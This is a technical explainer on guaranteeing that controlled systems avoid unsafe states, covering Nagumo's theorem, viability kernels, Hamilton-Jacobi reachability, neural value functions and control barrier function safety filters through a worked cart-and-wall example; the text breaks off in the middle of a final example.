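# Guaranteeing that a system's trajectories avoid unsafe states: control barrier functions, viability theory and verification

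## What does it mean to guarantee that a system never enters an unsafe set?

In control theory, a safety guarantee is a proof that a controlled system, such as a robot arm or an aircraft, will never reach a set of states that its designers have marked as unsafe. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system. It covers all future time and normally a whole range of starting conditions, which no amount of testing can do. Viability theory, control barrier functions and formal verification all contribute to such proofs in the same basic way, by finding a set of states that the system cannot leave and checking that it contains no unsafe states.

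### A cart and a wall

A cart on a straight track already shows most of what makes the problem hard. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, uses it to expose faulty safety claims in robotics. The cart's position p is its distance from a wall at p = 0. Its velocity v is negative when it moves towards the wall. Together the two numbers make up the state, x = (p, v). A motor accelerates the cart by an amount u, the input, which the controller chooses at every moment and which cannot exceed 1 in either direction: |u| ≤ 1. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. With a dot for the rate of change over time, they are

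ṗ = v,  v̇ = u.

Most of the literature uses the general form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u for the dynamics. The drift, f(x), is the rate at which the state changes when the input is zero, and g(x) is the effect of the input on that rate. For the cart, f(x) = (v, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1), because the position changes at rate v whatever the motor does, and the motor directly changes only the velocity. A starting state and a rule for choosing u determine the path of the state over time, which is called its trajectory.

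The cart must never enter the states with p < 0, which lie beyond the wall. These states form the failure set, and all others, those with p ≥ 0, form the constraint set.

A state can be in the constraint set even though no control can keep the system there. For example, a cart at p = 1 with v = −2 needs 2 units of distance to stop at full braking, u = 1, but the wall is only 1 unit away. It hits the wall after about 0.6 units of time, still moving at a speed of 1.4. In general, a cart approaching at speed |v| needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it can avoid the wall only if p ≥ v²/2. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it.

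A controller therefore cannot stay safe just by refusing any step that would enter the failure set, because it may eventually have no other step left. Kim simulated a robot with limited acceleration moving among ten round obstacles. The controller checked only whether the robot's predicted position two time steps (0.02 seconds) ahead was collision-free. The robot collided in 87 to 93 per cent of runs, depending on its top speed. A robot whose velocity the controller could set directly had no collisions under a similar check. That robot can stop instantly, so it has no hopeless states.

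### Why "never" becomes a statement about sets

A claim that one trajectory never fails is a claim about infinitely many moments, and a claim about the system is a claim about infinitely many trajectories. Invariant sets make both manageable. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it from then on. A set is controlled invariant if, for every starting state in it, some allowed choice of inputs keeps the trajectory inside. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, stress the difference: controlled invariance concerns whether a suitable controller exists, and forward invariance concerns what happens under one particular controller. (Strictly, "from then on" means for as long as the equations have a solution, since some models run off to infinity in finite time.)

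For the cart, let C be the set of states with p ≥ 0 and, when the cart is approaching the wall, p ≥ v²/2. If the controller always applies u = 1, no trajectory leaves C. If it always applies u = 0, the cart coasts and hits the wall from every state in C with negative velocity. C is therefore controlled invariant, but it is forward invariant only under a controller that brakes in time. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues treat safety as a property of the closed loop, meaning the system together with its controller, and leave it undefined for a system without one.

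If a forward invariant set lies entirely in the constraint set, every trajectory that starts in it avoids failure forever. Conversely, if a controller that picks the input from the current state keeps the system out of the failure set from certain starting states, the states those trajectories visit form a forward invariant set that contains no failure states. This set is invariant because a trajectory that passes through one of its states continues through others in the set. We can therefore look for invariant sets instead of individual trajectories without missing any starting state that such a controller can keep safe. A controlled invariant set inside the constraint set is a safe set, and the largest safe set is the viability kernel.

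### Nagumo's theorem

In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a condition for checking that a set is invariant without following every trajectory in it. A closed set (one that includes its boundary) is forward invariant exactly when, at every point of the boundary, the velocity of the state points into the set or along the boundary.

For a set with a smooth boundary this becomes a formula. Choose a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, and write F(x) for the velocity of the state once the controller has chosen the input. In the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give it, the theorem reads

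C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} is forward invariant  ⇔  ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · F(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The gradient ∇h(x) is the direction in which h rises fastest, so on the boundary it points straight into the set. The product ∇h(x) · F(x) is the rate at which h changes as the state moves. If that rate is never negative on the boundary, h cannot fall from zero to below zero.

The cart's set C has h = p − v²/2 when v < 0 and h = p when v ≥ 0. The two pieces of the boundary join without a corner. On the curved piece,

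ḣ = ṗ − v·v̇ = v − vu = v(1 − u).

Since v is negative there, this is at least zero only if u ≥ 1, and the motor allows no more than 1. Full braking is therefore the only input that keeps the cart in C on that part of the boundary. On the straight piece, where p = 0 and v ≥ 0, ḣ = v, so any input satisfies the condition. The cart can therefore be kept in C for all time from any starting state in C.

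For the constraint set, h = p and ḣ = v. This rate is negative whenever the cart is at the wall and moving towards it, and it does not depend on u, so no controller can make the set forward invariant. Lin and colleagues state the corresponding test for a system whose controller has not been chosen: when the allowed inputs form a bounded, convex set, a set of states with a smooth boundary is controlled invariant if and only if, at each boundary point, at least one allowed input gives ḣ ≥ 0.

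Checking velocities at the boundary is enough because trajectories are continuous, so a trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. At an interior point, no velocity can take it out of the set immediately. The dynamics give the velocity directly, so the check doesn't require solving the differential equation, which has no closed-form solution for most nonlinear systems. The check is an inequality that doesn't involve time but must hold at each of the infinitely many points on a fixed surface. A little algebra was enough to check it for the cart, but this can be very hard for a system with many state variables.

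Computer scientists prove properties of programs in the same way. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, considered programs whose concurrent processes can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. He defines a class of legitimate states, shows that the program starts in one, and shows that any single step from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state. He proves, for example, that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, make the parallel exact with a form of mathematical induction over continuous time. From it they derive procedures that let a computer decide whether a set is invariant when polynomials describe both the set and the dynamics.

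One easily overlooked condition of the smooth version of the theorem is that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. For example, suppose x falls steadily, with ẋ = −1, and h = x³ describes the set x ≥ 0. At the boundary ḣ = −3x² = 0, so the inequality ḣ ≥ 0 holds even though the state leaves the set. With h = x, ḣ = −1 and the inequality correctly fails.

The other condition is that each starting state must have only one possible future. Under ẋ = 2√|x|, the velocity at x = 0 is zero, so the set x ≤ 0 passes the test. One solution starting at zero stays there for ever, but x = t² is also a solution, and it leaves the set immediately. Control theorists exclude such cases by assuming a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sharply the velocity can change between neighbouring states. Nagumo did not assume uniqueness, and he proved a weaker result. His first theorem, as translated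 in Menner and Lavretsky's *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024), gives the condition under which at least one solution from each point stays in the set. The proof joins nearby points of the set into a broken line that almost follows the dynamics, then shortens the pieces until the line converges to a true solution. Sets with corners need a more general notion of "pointing inward".

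### Trials and penalties

A long record of success does not guarantee safety. Kim points out that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next one, and that robotics demonstrations usually rest on between ten and a hundred trials. Successful trials can only bound the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with a small probability r, the chance of n successes in a row is about e^(−rn), which drops to 5 per cent when n reaches 3/r. After a million trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about three in a million.

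Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show by driving alone that autonomous cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Smith (2018) quotes this calculation in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. It comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose report *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. For aviation, Hobbs and colleagues cite a stricter threshold of one event in a billion flight hours, which by the same arithmetic would take three billion hours without such an event to demonstrate.

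One advantage of trials is that they can run on the real machine. A proof applies to the model, and it no longer covers the machine if the two differ too much.

Penalties in a cost function are another common substitute. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, designers often subtract a large amount for each failure. But the optimiser can trade this penalty against other gains. If arriving early earns 50 points and hitting the wall loses 40, the best-scoring controller may well hit the wall. Kim calls such systems "safety-informed" at best.

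Penalties can still work if they are large enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that above some finite penalty, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, provided that a doomed system always fails within some time T. Raising the penalty further does not harm the controller's performance on its task. But the threshold grows in proportion to e^(T/τ), where τ is the time scale on which the controller discounts future rewards. If T is ten times τ, that factor is about 22,000. The minimum penalty is often impossible to compute, and the theorem applies to exactly optimal controllers, while learning algorithms produce approximate ones.

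The result also no longer holds once the designer tolerates a little risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one safe and one that earns a reward and then fails, in which the best controller within the risk limit takes the failing action 10 per cent of the time. No penalty makes that controller the only optimum. The optimal controller always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10, while at exactly 10 every mixture of the two actions scores the same. A penalty can therefore help an engineer find a safe controller, but someone still has to prove that the controller is safe.

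### Safety and liveness

A cart that parks at p = 5 and never moves again satisfies every requirement so far, none of which involves getting anywhere. Lamport called a requirement that something will not happen a safety property, and a requirement that something must happen a liveness property. A collision violates safety at a definite moment, and no later behaviour can undo it, but a cart that has not yet reached its goal may still do so.

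Ames and colleagues apply the distinction to control theory, where invariance of a set is a safety property and convergence to a target is a liveness property. They argue that control theorists had long focused far more on convergence, for which the standard tool was the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases until the system reaches its target. A controller can be proven safe and still be useless because it never makes progress toward its target.

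### From Nagumo to control barrier functions

Nagumo presented his paper on differential equations, in German, on 16 May 1942 at the Imperial University of Osaka. Oskar Perron had earlier proved that certain equations have a solution enclosed between two given curves, and Nagumo wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for solutions to remain in a set. Other mathematicians rediscovered the theorem several times, including Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around 1970.

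Viability theory dates from 1976 and owes most to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. It extended the study of invariant sets to systems with control inputs, where the corresponding sets are called controlled invariant. Its early applications were in biology and economics as well as engineering.

In the 2000s researchers needed to verify hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches, as a thermostat does. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for this purpose in 2004. A barrier certificate is a function that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on the failure set, and never increasing along a trajectory, so no trajectory can go from a starting state to the failure set. Ames and colleagues observe that this work seems to have independently rediscovered Nagumo's theorem. The word "barrier" came from optimisation, where barrier functions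 keep a search away from forbidden regions.

Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer published the first control barrier function in 2007. In effect, they required that there always be an input that makes ḣ ≥ 0. Applied throughout the set, this condition is stricter than safety requires, because the cart would have to brake at full power whenever it moved towards the wall, even from a kilometre away. The present form dates from the 2010s and relaxes the condition to ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The cart may then approach the wall quickly while h is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. A special case of the relaxed condition had already appeared in viability theory.

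## From which states can the unsafe set still be avoided?

The cart's safe set C, in which p ≥ v²/2 whenever the cart is approaching the wall, is also the largest one possible. To see why, take metres and seconds as the units and suppose that the cart brakes as hard as it can, with u = 1. If it starts at position p with negative velocity v, its position after t seconds is

p(t) = p + vt + t²/2.

Under full braking, the cart stops after |v| seconds at p − v²/2, its closest point to the wall. With any weaker braking, its position at that moment would be lower. So if p − v²/2 is negative, no choice of inputs can keep the cart from hitting the wall.

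Suppose two carts are both 2 metres from the wall. The first starts at (p, v) = (2, −2), and full braking stops it after 2 seconds at exactly p = 0. It touches the wall but never enters the failure set, which contains only the states with p < 0. The second starts at (2, −3) and would need 4.5 metres to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at 2.2 metres per second after about 0.76 seconds, since the smaller root of 2 − 3t + t²/2 = 0 is t = 3 − √5.

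The first of these states is in the viability kernel and the second is not. The kernel is the largest safe set, and it contains every state from which some choice of inputs avoids failure forever. Massiani and colleagues point out that every trajectory starting outside the kernel fails within a finite time. Such a trajectory cannot enter the kernel before it fails, because then its starting state would have been in the kernel too. The kernel can be empty, as it is for a car with no brakes in a dead-end street.

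### Which inputs keep the system in the kernel?

A controller also needs the regulation map, which assigns to each state in the kernel the inputs that keep the system in the kernel. Well inside C, the cart can accelerate or brake freely for a moment, but on the curved part of the boundary the map allows only u = 1.

The definition is simplest in discrete time, where the controller picks a new input at every step and f(x, u) now stands for the next state. An input u is in the regulation map at x if f(x, u) is in the kernel. A controller that always picks its input from this map always keeps the state out of the unsafe set, whatever its task.

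Two systems can have the same kernel but very different regulation maps. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) studied simple models of running in which a body bounces on a springy leg. The state is the body's height at the top of each hop, and the input is the angle at which the leg lands. They compared a straight leg with a jointed one whose stiffness changes as it bends. Both could keep running from the same heights, but the jointed leg had a much larger set of landing angles that worked, so its controller has more room for error. If each state has only one viable input, only one controller is safe, and it is hard to learn and sensitive to any uncertainty.

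In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train controllers, rewarding them for varying their inputs while forbidding failure. The controllers tended to avoid states with few viable inputs. They stayed further from the failure set and were more robust to random errors in their inputs, although the evidence for this robustness is experimental.

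### The kernel algorithm

For most systems there is no formula like p ≥ v²/2, and engineers compute the kernel numerically. The standard algorithm starts with the constraint set, K₀, and repeatedly deletes states. In each pass it keeps only the states from which some input leads back into the remaining set:

Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : f(x, u) is in Kₙ for some allowed u}.

The algorithm stops when a pass deletes no states. Liniger and Lygeros (2017) explain in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* that the states that are never deleted form the viability kernel if the constraint set is closed and the dynamics meet mild continuity conditions.

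To try this on the cart, suppose that the motor holds each input for one second. The next state is then

p′ = p + v + u/2,  v′ = v + u.

The first pass deletes the states from which even full braking puts the cart beyond the wall one second later. With u = 1, staying out of the wall requires p + v + 1/2 ≥ 0, so the survivors have p ≥ |v| − 1/2 if they are approaching. The state (2, −3) goes immediately, since it would need p ≥ 2.5. The second pass deletes states from which every input leads to a state that the first pass deleted, which adds the condition p ≥ 2|v| − 2. In general, pass n adds

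p ≥ n|v| − n²/2.

At a speed of 4, the smallest permitted distance rises from 0 to 3.5, 6, 7.5 and finally 8 over four passes. This last value equals v²/2, and later passes don't change it. Pass n adds a condition whose boundary is a straight line touching the curve p = v²/2 at |v| = n, so the algorithm narrows the constraint set towards the kernel one line at a time. The states left after n passes are those from which the cart can stay in the constraint set for n steps.

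The resulting set is slightly too large at speeds between whole numbers. The state (1, −1.5) remains after every pass because, under full braking, the cart is exactly at the wall after one second and again after two, but between those times it is up to 12.5 centimetres beyond the wall. Liniger and Lygeros prevent this by also rejecting any input whose path between two steps leaves the constraint set.

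Heim and Spröwitz run the algorithm on pairs of states and inputs. They delete each pair whose next state is no longer in the set, drop the states with no pairs left, and repeat. When the process ends, the surviving pairs are the regulation map and the surviving states are the kernel.

### Worst-case disturbances

Wind, slopes and opponents also move the system. If d stands for such a disturbance and g(x, u, d) for the next state, a state should survive only if the controller has an answer to every disturbance within some known limit:

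Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : for every d there is a u such that g(x, u, d) is in Kₙ}.

The discriminating kernel is the set of states from which a system can be kept safe under every allowed disturbance. Suppose gusts can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction. The cart's guaranteed deceleration is then only 0.8, and its stopping distance grows from v²/2 to v²/1.6. From the state (2, −2), the cart now needs 2.5 metres to stop, so that state is no longer safe.

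The order in "for every d there is a u" matters because it lets the controller choose u after seeing the disturbance d. If the controller has to choose first, it needs a single u that works for every d, and it may be able to avoid the unsafe set from fewer states. For the cart, both orders give the same set of states, since full braking is the best response to any gust. The sets differ when the controller has to cancel a push that may come from the left or the right.

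### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The kernel algorithm gives only a yes or no for each state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability asks how close the system must come to failure, which turns the same question into an optimal control problem. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. For the cart, l = p. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe a controller that tries to keep the smallest distance along the trajectory as large as possible. The safety value function V records the best result it can achieve:

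V(x) = max over controllers of the minimum over time of l(x(t)).

If there are disturbances, they play the opposing side in a two-player game and try to make the same quantity small.

The cart's value is V = p − v²/2 when it is approaching the wall and V = p otherwise. This is the function h that described C in the test of Nagumo's theorem. V is 0 at (2, −2) and −2.5 at (2, −3), where even with the best braking the cart would travel 2.5 metres past the wall if the wall did not stop it.

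In discrete time, V satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value at one state to the values at the possible next states:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin after the next step. With disturbances, "max over u" becomes "max over u of the min over d". Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*.

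The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly the viability kernel. If V(x) ≥ 0, both terms in the Bellman equation are non-negative. So x is not in the failure set, and some input leads to another state with V ≥ 0. The states with V ≥ 0 thus form a safe set, and every safe set lies in the kernel. In the other direction, from any state in the kernel some controller keeps l non-negative for ever, and V, as the best achievable result, is at least as high. (If the failure set includes its own boundary, where l = 0, the safe states are those with V > 0.)

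Computing V extends the kernel algorithm by giving each state a number. The computation starts from V₀ = l and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. After n rounds, the states with Vₙ ≥ 0 are exactly the set Kₙ. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which deals with controllers that depend on neural-network perception, obtains its maximal safe set as the limit of such a sequence.

The iteration's starting point matters because the Bellman equation has other solutions. For example, any constant below the lowest value of l satisfies it but would mark every state as unsafe. V is the largest solution, and the iteration reaches it by starting from l and moving down.

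Reinforcement learning methods usually ensure a unique solution by discounting the future, which multiplies the value of each later step by a factor γ below 1. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) show in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that this fails here because discounted margins shrink to zero over time. Every safe state then gets the value 0, so a positive value can no longer prove safety. They therefore set γ = 1 when the system only has to avoid failure.

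In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name. If V(τ, x) is the best achievable margin over the next τ seconds and F is the velocity of the state, then

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − l } = 0,  where H = max over u of the min over d of ∇V · F(x, u, d).

At each state, at least one of the two terms is zero. Either V = l, and the system need never get closer to failure than it is now, or its closest approach lies ahead and V changes with τ at the rate H. For a cart approaching the wall with ample time left, ∇V · F = v(1 − u), the same expression as in Nagumo's test. Its maximum is 0, at u = 1, so full braking preserves the margin and anything less reduces it.

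### What a grid costs, and how it can be wrong

A computer usually stores V or the kernel on a grid of states. With 100 values for each state variable, the cart needs 10,000 grid points, but a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with 13 state variables needs 10²⁶. More efficient methods exist for special classes of systems, but Heim and Spröwitz say these methods are usually limited to six to ten state variables.

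Finite grids also introduce errors, since the next state usually falls between grid points. The standard remedy is to treat any grid point within half a grid spacing of the next state as reachable, but this can make unsafe states look safe. In the one-second version of the cart, suppose grid points are one unit apart in both position and velocity. From (1, −2), full braking leads to (−0.5, −1), which is beyond the wall. But the grid point (0, −1) is half a unit away, so the algorithm counts it as reachable. From there, full braking leads to (−0.5, 0), and the algorithm counts (0, 0) as reachable, where the cart can stay. No pass therefore deletes (1, −2), even though the real cart cannot avoid the wall from there.

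A finer grid reduces this error but does not make the result a proof. Tabbara and colleagues note that the computed kernel may neither lie inside the true kernel nor contain it. The same is true of the usual numerical solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which become exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero.

Liniger and Lygeros treat the rounding error as a disturbance. If a state lies within r of a grid point, and the dynamics can stretch distances by at most a factor L in one step, then its next state lies within Lr of the one computed for the grid point. They compute the discriminating kernel, letting an imaginary opponent choose any error up to that size. From every state in the cell around a grid point in the kernel, some input then leads to another such cell. Allowing for the error makes the computed set smaller, especially on coarse grids.

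Tabbara and colleagues put lower and upper bounds on V that hold at any grid resolution. Their method divides the state space into cells. For each cell and input, it finds every cell the system could reach in one step from anywhere in that cell. The lower bound uses the smallest value l could take in the cell and assumes the system always moves to the worst reachable cell. The upper bound uses the largest value and assumes the system always moves to the best one. A positive lower bound proves that every state in the cell is safe. If the controller has finitely many inputs, an upper bound of zero or less proves that every state in the cell is doomed. The method splits the undecided cells in two and repeats the calculation. It would not certify the cart at (1, −2), because some of the cells reachable from there are beyond the wall.

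In one test, a car that moved at constant speed and steered left or right had to avoid a round obstacle and stay within a square area. On a grid of 1.7 million cells, the method proved 56 per cent of the cells safe and 27 per cent unsafe, leaving about 17 per cent undecided. Tabbara and colleagues then simulated the car for 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and the margin never fell below its bound.

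They also tested the harder problem of reaching a target without failing on the way. For a point moving in a plane with limited acceleration, which is the cart example extended to two dimensions, the method classified 94 per cent of the four-dimensional state space in 32 minutes. For a car model with five state variables, it had classified only 11.5 per cent when it ran out of memory on a laptop with 18 gigabytes. The bounds are reliable on any grid, but the time and memory needed still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The bounds apply to the discrete-time model, which a numerical solver produced from continuous equations in these experiments, and they did not include the solver's error.

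### Racing with a precomputed kernel

Much of this computation happens before the system starts to move, and the result can make the controller faster. Liniger and Lygeros raced toy cars, about 10 centimetres long, around a track 37 centimetres wide. Their planner builds each path from three 0.16-second segments of constant velocity and picks the path that gets furthest along the track. A car that stays on the track for that half second may still be going too fast for the next bend. They therefore computed the kernel for the planner's model, which has four state variables, and allowed only paths whose segments end inside the kernel. The planner can then always find another path at the next step, as long as the model is accurate.

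Computing the kernel took 12 hours on the finer of two grids, which had 157 million points. The version that allows for rounding errors took 4.6 days. The tables of safe states and inputs filled 4.4 gigabytes.

In simulation, the kernel cut the typical planning time from 44 milliseconds to about 1 millisecond, because the planner could discard bad paths early. Without it, planning sometimes took 334 milliseconds, although the controller had to act every 20 milliseconds. Average lap times fell from 8.77 seconds to 8.57 with the coarser grid and 8.39 with the finer one.

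The effect on safety is less clear. Out of 10,000 time steps, the car was off the track in 10 without the kernel and in 0 to 6 with it, depending on the version. The version that allowed for rounding errors did no better than the ordinary one. It also failed completely on one track with extra obstacles, where its kernel was empty. A controller with the ordinary kernel found a way through. The real cars broke the track limits more than 40 times in 200 seconds with both versions, even though Liniger and Lygeros had added a safety margin. They attribute this mainly to differences between the model and the cars.

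### Learning the value function

Neural networks can replace the grid. In DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021), a network takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. The network is trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states. According to *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), the memory needed for training depends on how complicated V is, not on grid resolution.

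This approach loses the proof, because a trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. DeepReach also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, although an underestimate only makes the controller overcautious, while an overestimate can make unsafe states look safe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured these errors on a problem in which one aircraft must avoid another that is trying to hit it. The problem has a version with three state variables, which can still be solved on a grid, and an equivalent version with six. DeepReach labelled 0.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe in the first version and 1.2 per cent in the second.

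Such errors are rare, but they lie along the boundary of the kernel, where the controller has to decide whether to take evasive action. Givens and colleagues used the learned V as a safety filter, which lets the aircraft fly normally until V reaches zero and then takes over. Every flight started from a state that the grid solution had shown to be safe. In the six-variable version, the aircraft still collided in 3.4 per cent of flights against an opponent that turned towards it, and in 9.8 per cent against one that used a learned worst-case strategy. Without the filter, the figures were 14 and 16 per cent.

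ConDR trains a neural network to underestimate the value function V. A function lies below the true V if it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with "≤ 0" in place of "= 0" and starts no higher than l. Using such a function may misclassify a safe state as unsafe, but never an unsafe state as safe. ConDR builds the condition V ≤ l into the network and trains the other term, ∂V/∂τ − H, to stay below −ε, where ε is a small safety margin. The exact solution of this modified problem is at most ετ below the true value.

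In the six-variable problem, ConDR reduced the share of unsafe states labelled safe to 0.06 per cent, and the collision rates to 2.1 and 7.8 per cent. However, it labelled safe states unsafe about twice as often as DeepReach did. The theorem requires the inequality to hold everywhere, but the trained networks violated it at 1 to 3 per cent of sampled states. A quadrotor with 13 state variables collided in 5.2 per cent of flights with ConDR, 8.1 per cent with DeepReach and 8.5 per cent with no filter. There is no exact solution to compare these results with, so some of those flights may have started in states from which a collision was unavoidable.

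Better training data can also help, because the states near the boundary of the kernel matter most and uniform sampling rarely hits them. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) finds these states by looking for trajectories that only just stay safe. Under suitable smoothness conditions, such a trajectory touches the edge of the constraint set without crossing it, as the cart from (2, −2) does when it comes to rest at the wall. Running the dynamics backwards from the point of contact traces out the boundary of the kernel. For the cart, this gives the curve p = v²/2 directly.

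After training, a statistical test can measure how reliable the network is. The method in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) accepts a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds a threshold δ. It uses sampled states to choose δ so that, with high confidence, at most a small fraction of the accepted states are unsafe. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, adds that the learned value may differ from the margin the learned controller achieves, and uses a similar test to decide when that controller should take over.

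These tests can show that a value function is useless. Feng and colleagues trained three methods to fly a quadrotor through a gate, and allowed a violation rate of at most 1 per cent. A reinforcement-learning method labelled 68 per cent of the state space safe, but its controller failed from every starting state they tried, and the test accepted none of the set. Their own method labelled 3.7 per cent safe, and nearly all of that passed. This low figure is realistic, because most random starting states were already falling too fast to recover. They also trained value functions for systems with up to 80 state variables, far more than any grid-based method can handle.

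But this kind of statistical bound applies to states drawn at random, and a controller in operation doesn't visit states at random. The unsafe 1 per cent could be clustered along its usual route.

Other researchers try to recover a stronger guarantee. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) presents HJ-PATCH, which recomputes a nearly correct value function on a grid, updating only some of the states in each round. If the process converges, it recovers the viability kernel of the initial candidate set, up to the resolution of the grid. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a way to verify the network itself. A search looks for states that violate the required conditions, and training continues on those counterexamples. Periodically, a mixed-integer programming solver, which can check a whole region at once, tries to prove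 that no violations remain. The procedure models the dynamics with a second neural network trained on sampled data, so a successful proof covers the real system only as far as that network is accurate.

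## How does a control barrier function keep a system inside a safe set?

A control barrier function (CBF) can keep a system safe without the heavy computation needed to find the viability kernel. The CBF only has to describe one safe set, which need not be the largest, and for a simple system an engineer can often write it down and check it with algebra.

Let h be a function with continuous derivatives, and let C be the set of states where h ≥ 0. Along a trajectory of ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, h changes at the rate

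ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u,  where L_f h = ∇h · f and L_g h = ∇h · g.

The first term, L_f h, is the rate at which h would change with no input. The second is the input's contribution, and L_g h has one entry for each component of u. The function h is a CBF if some class-K function α satisfies

sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

at every state x in a region D that contains C. Here U is the set of allowed inputs, and the supremum (sup) is the highest rate that they can achieve or come arbitrarily close to. The controller must therefore always be able to keep h from falling faster than α(h). On the boundary α(h) = 0, and the inequality becomes the test from Nagumo's theorem.

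### Why the state stays inside

The main theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it, is that if h is a CBF on D and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of C, then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose input satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) at every state in D makes C forward invariant.

To see why, compare h with a number y that starts at the same value and falls as fast as the inequality permits:

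ẏ = −α(y),  y(0) = h(x(0)).

Whenever h comes down to the same value as y, it falls no faster than y does, so it never drops below y. And y never becomes negative, because its rate of fall shrinks to zero as y does. If α(h) = γh for some constant γ > 0, the solution is y = h(x(0))e^(−γt), so

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt).

A state that starts strictly inside C therefore never even reaches the boundary.

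The gradient condition excludes cases like the earlier example, h = x³ with ẋ = −1, which passes Nagumo's test even though the trajectory leaves C. The example also satisfies the CBF inequality inside C, since ḣ = −3x² equals −α(h) for α(h) = 3h^(2/3). It violates the inequality just outside C, where h is negative. There −α(h) is positive, so h would have to rise, but ḣ is still negative. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, note that the gradient condition is unnecessary if the inequality also holds outside C.

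The inequality also helps when noise or model error pushes the state out of C, because the controller then has to make h rise, which brings the state back towards C. An earlier kind of CBF grew to infinity at the boundary and had no meaning beyond it. Even with the newer kind, the system has already failed by the time it returns if the boundary of C is also the edge of the failure set.

The inequality is no stricter than requiring safety, at least when C is closed and bounded and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller of the kind considered here keeps the state in C, then h satisfies the CBF condition on C for some α. Under that controller, the maximum rate at which h decreases over the states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r is finite, and by Nagumo's theorem any such decrease must vanish as r shrinks to zero. A class-K function of r that is at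 least as large as this rate can serve as α.

### The safety filter

Most controllers aim at a task, such as reaching a goal, and may ignore safety. A safety filter corrects such a controller's proposed input, u_d, by choosing the nearest input that satisfies the inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_d‖²  subject to  L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The state is known when u is chosen, so h, L_f h and L_g h are numbers and the constraint is linear in u. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), which a computer can solve many times a second.

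With one constraint and no input limits, the filter doesn't even need a solver. Let

a = L_f h + L_g h u_d + α(h).

This is the amount by which the proposed input satisfies the inequality, or fails to if a is negative. The solution is

u = u_d  if a ≥ 0,
u = u_d − (a / ‖L_g h‖²) L_g hᵀ  if a < 0.

(The superscript ᵀ turns the row L_g h into a column.) If the proposed input violates the inequality, the filter changes it in the direction that raises ḣ most per unit of change, by just enough to satisfy the inequality.

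Suppose a robot moves along a line with a wall at x = 0, and the controller sets its velocity directly, so that ẋ = u. Let h = x and α(h) = h. Then L_f h = 0 and L_g h = 1, and the constraint is u ≥ −x. The robot starts at x = 3, and its task controller always proposes u_d = −2. Without a filter, the robot would hit the wall after 1.5 units of time.

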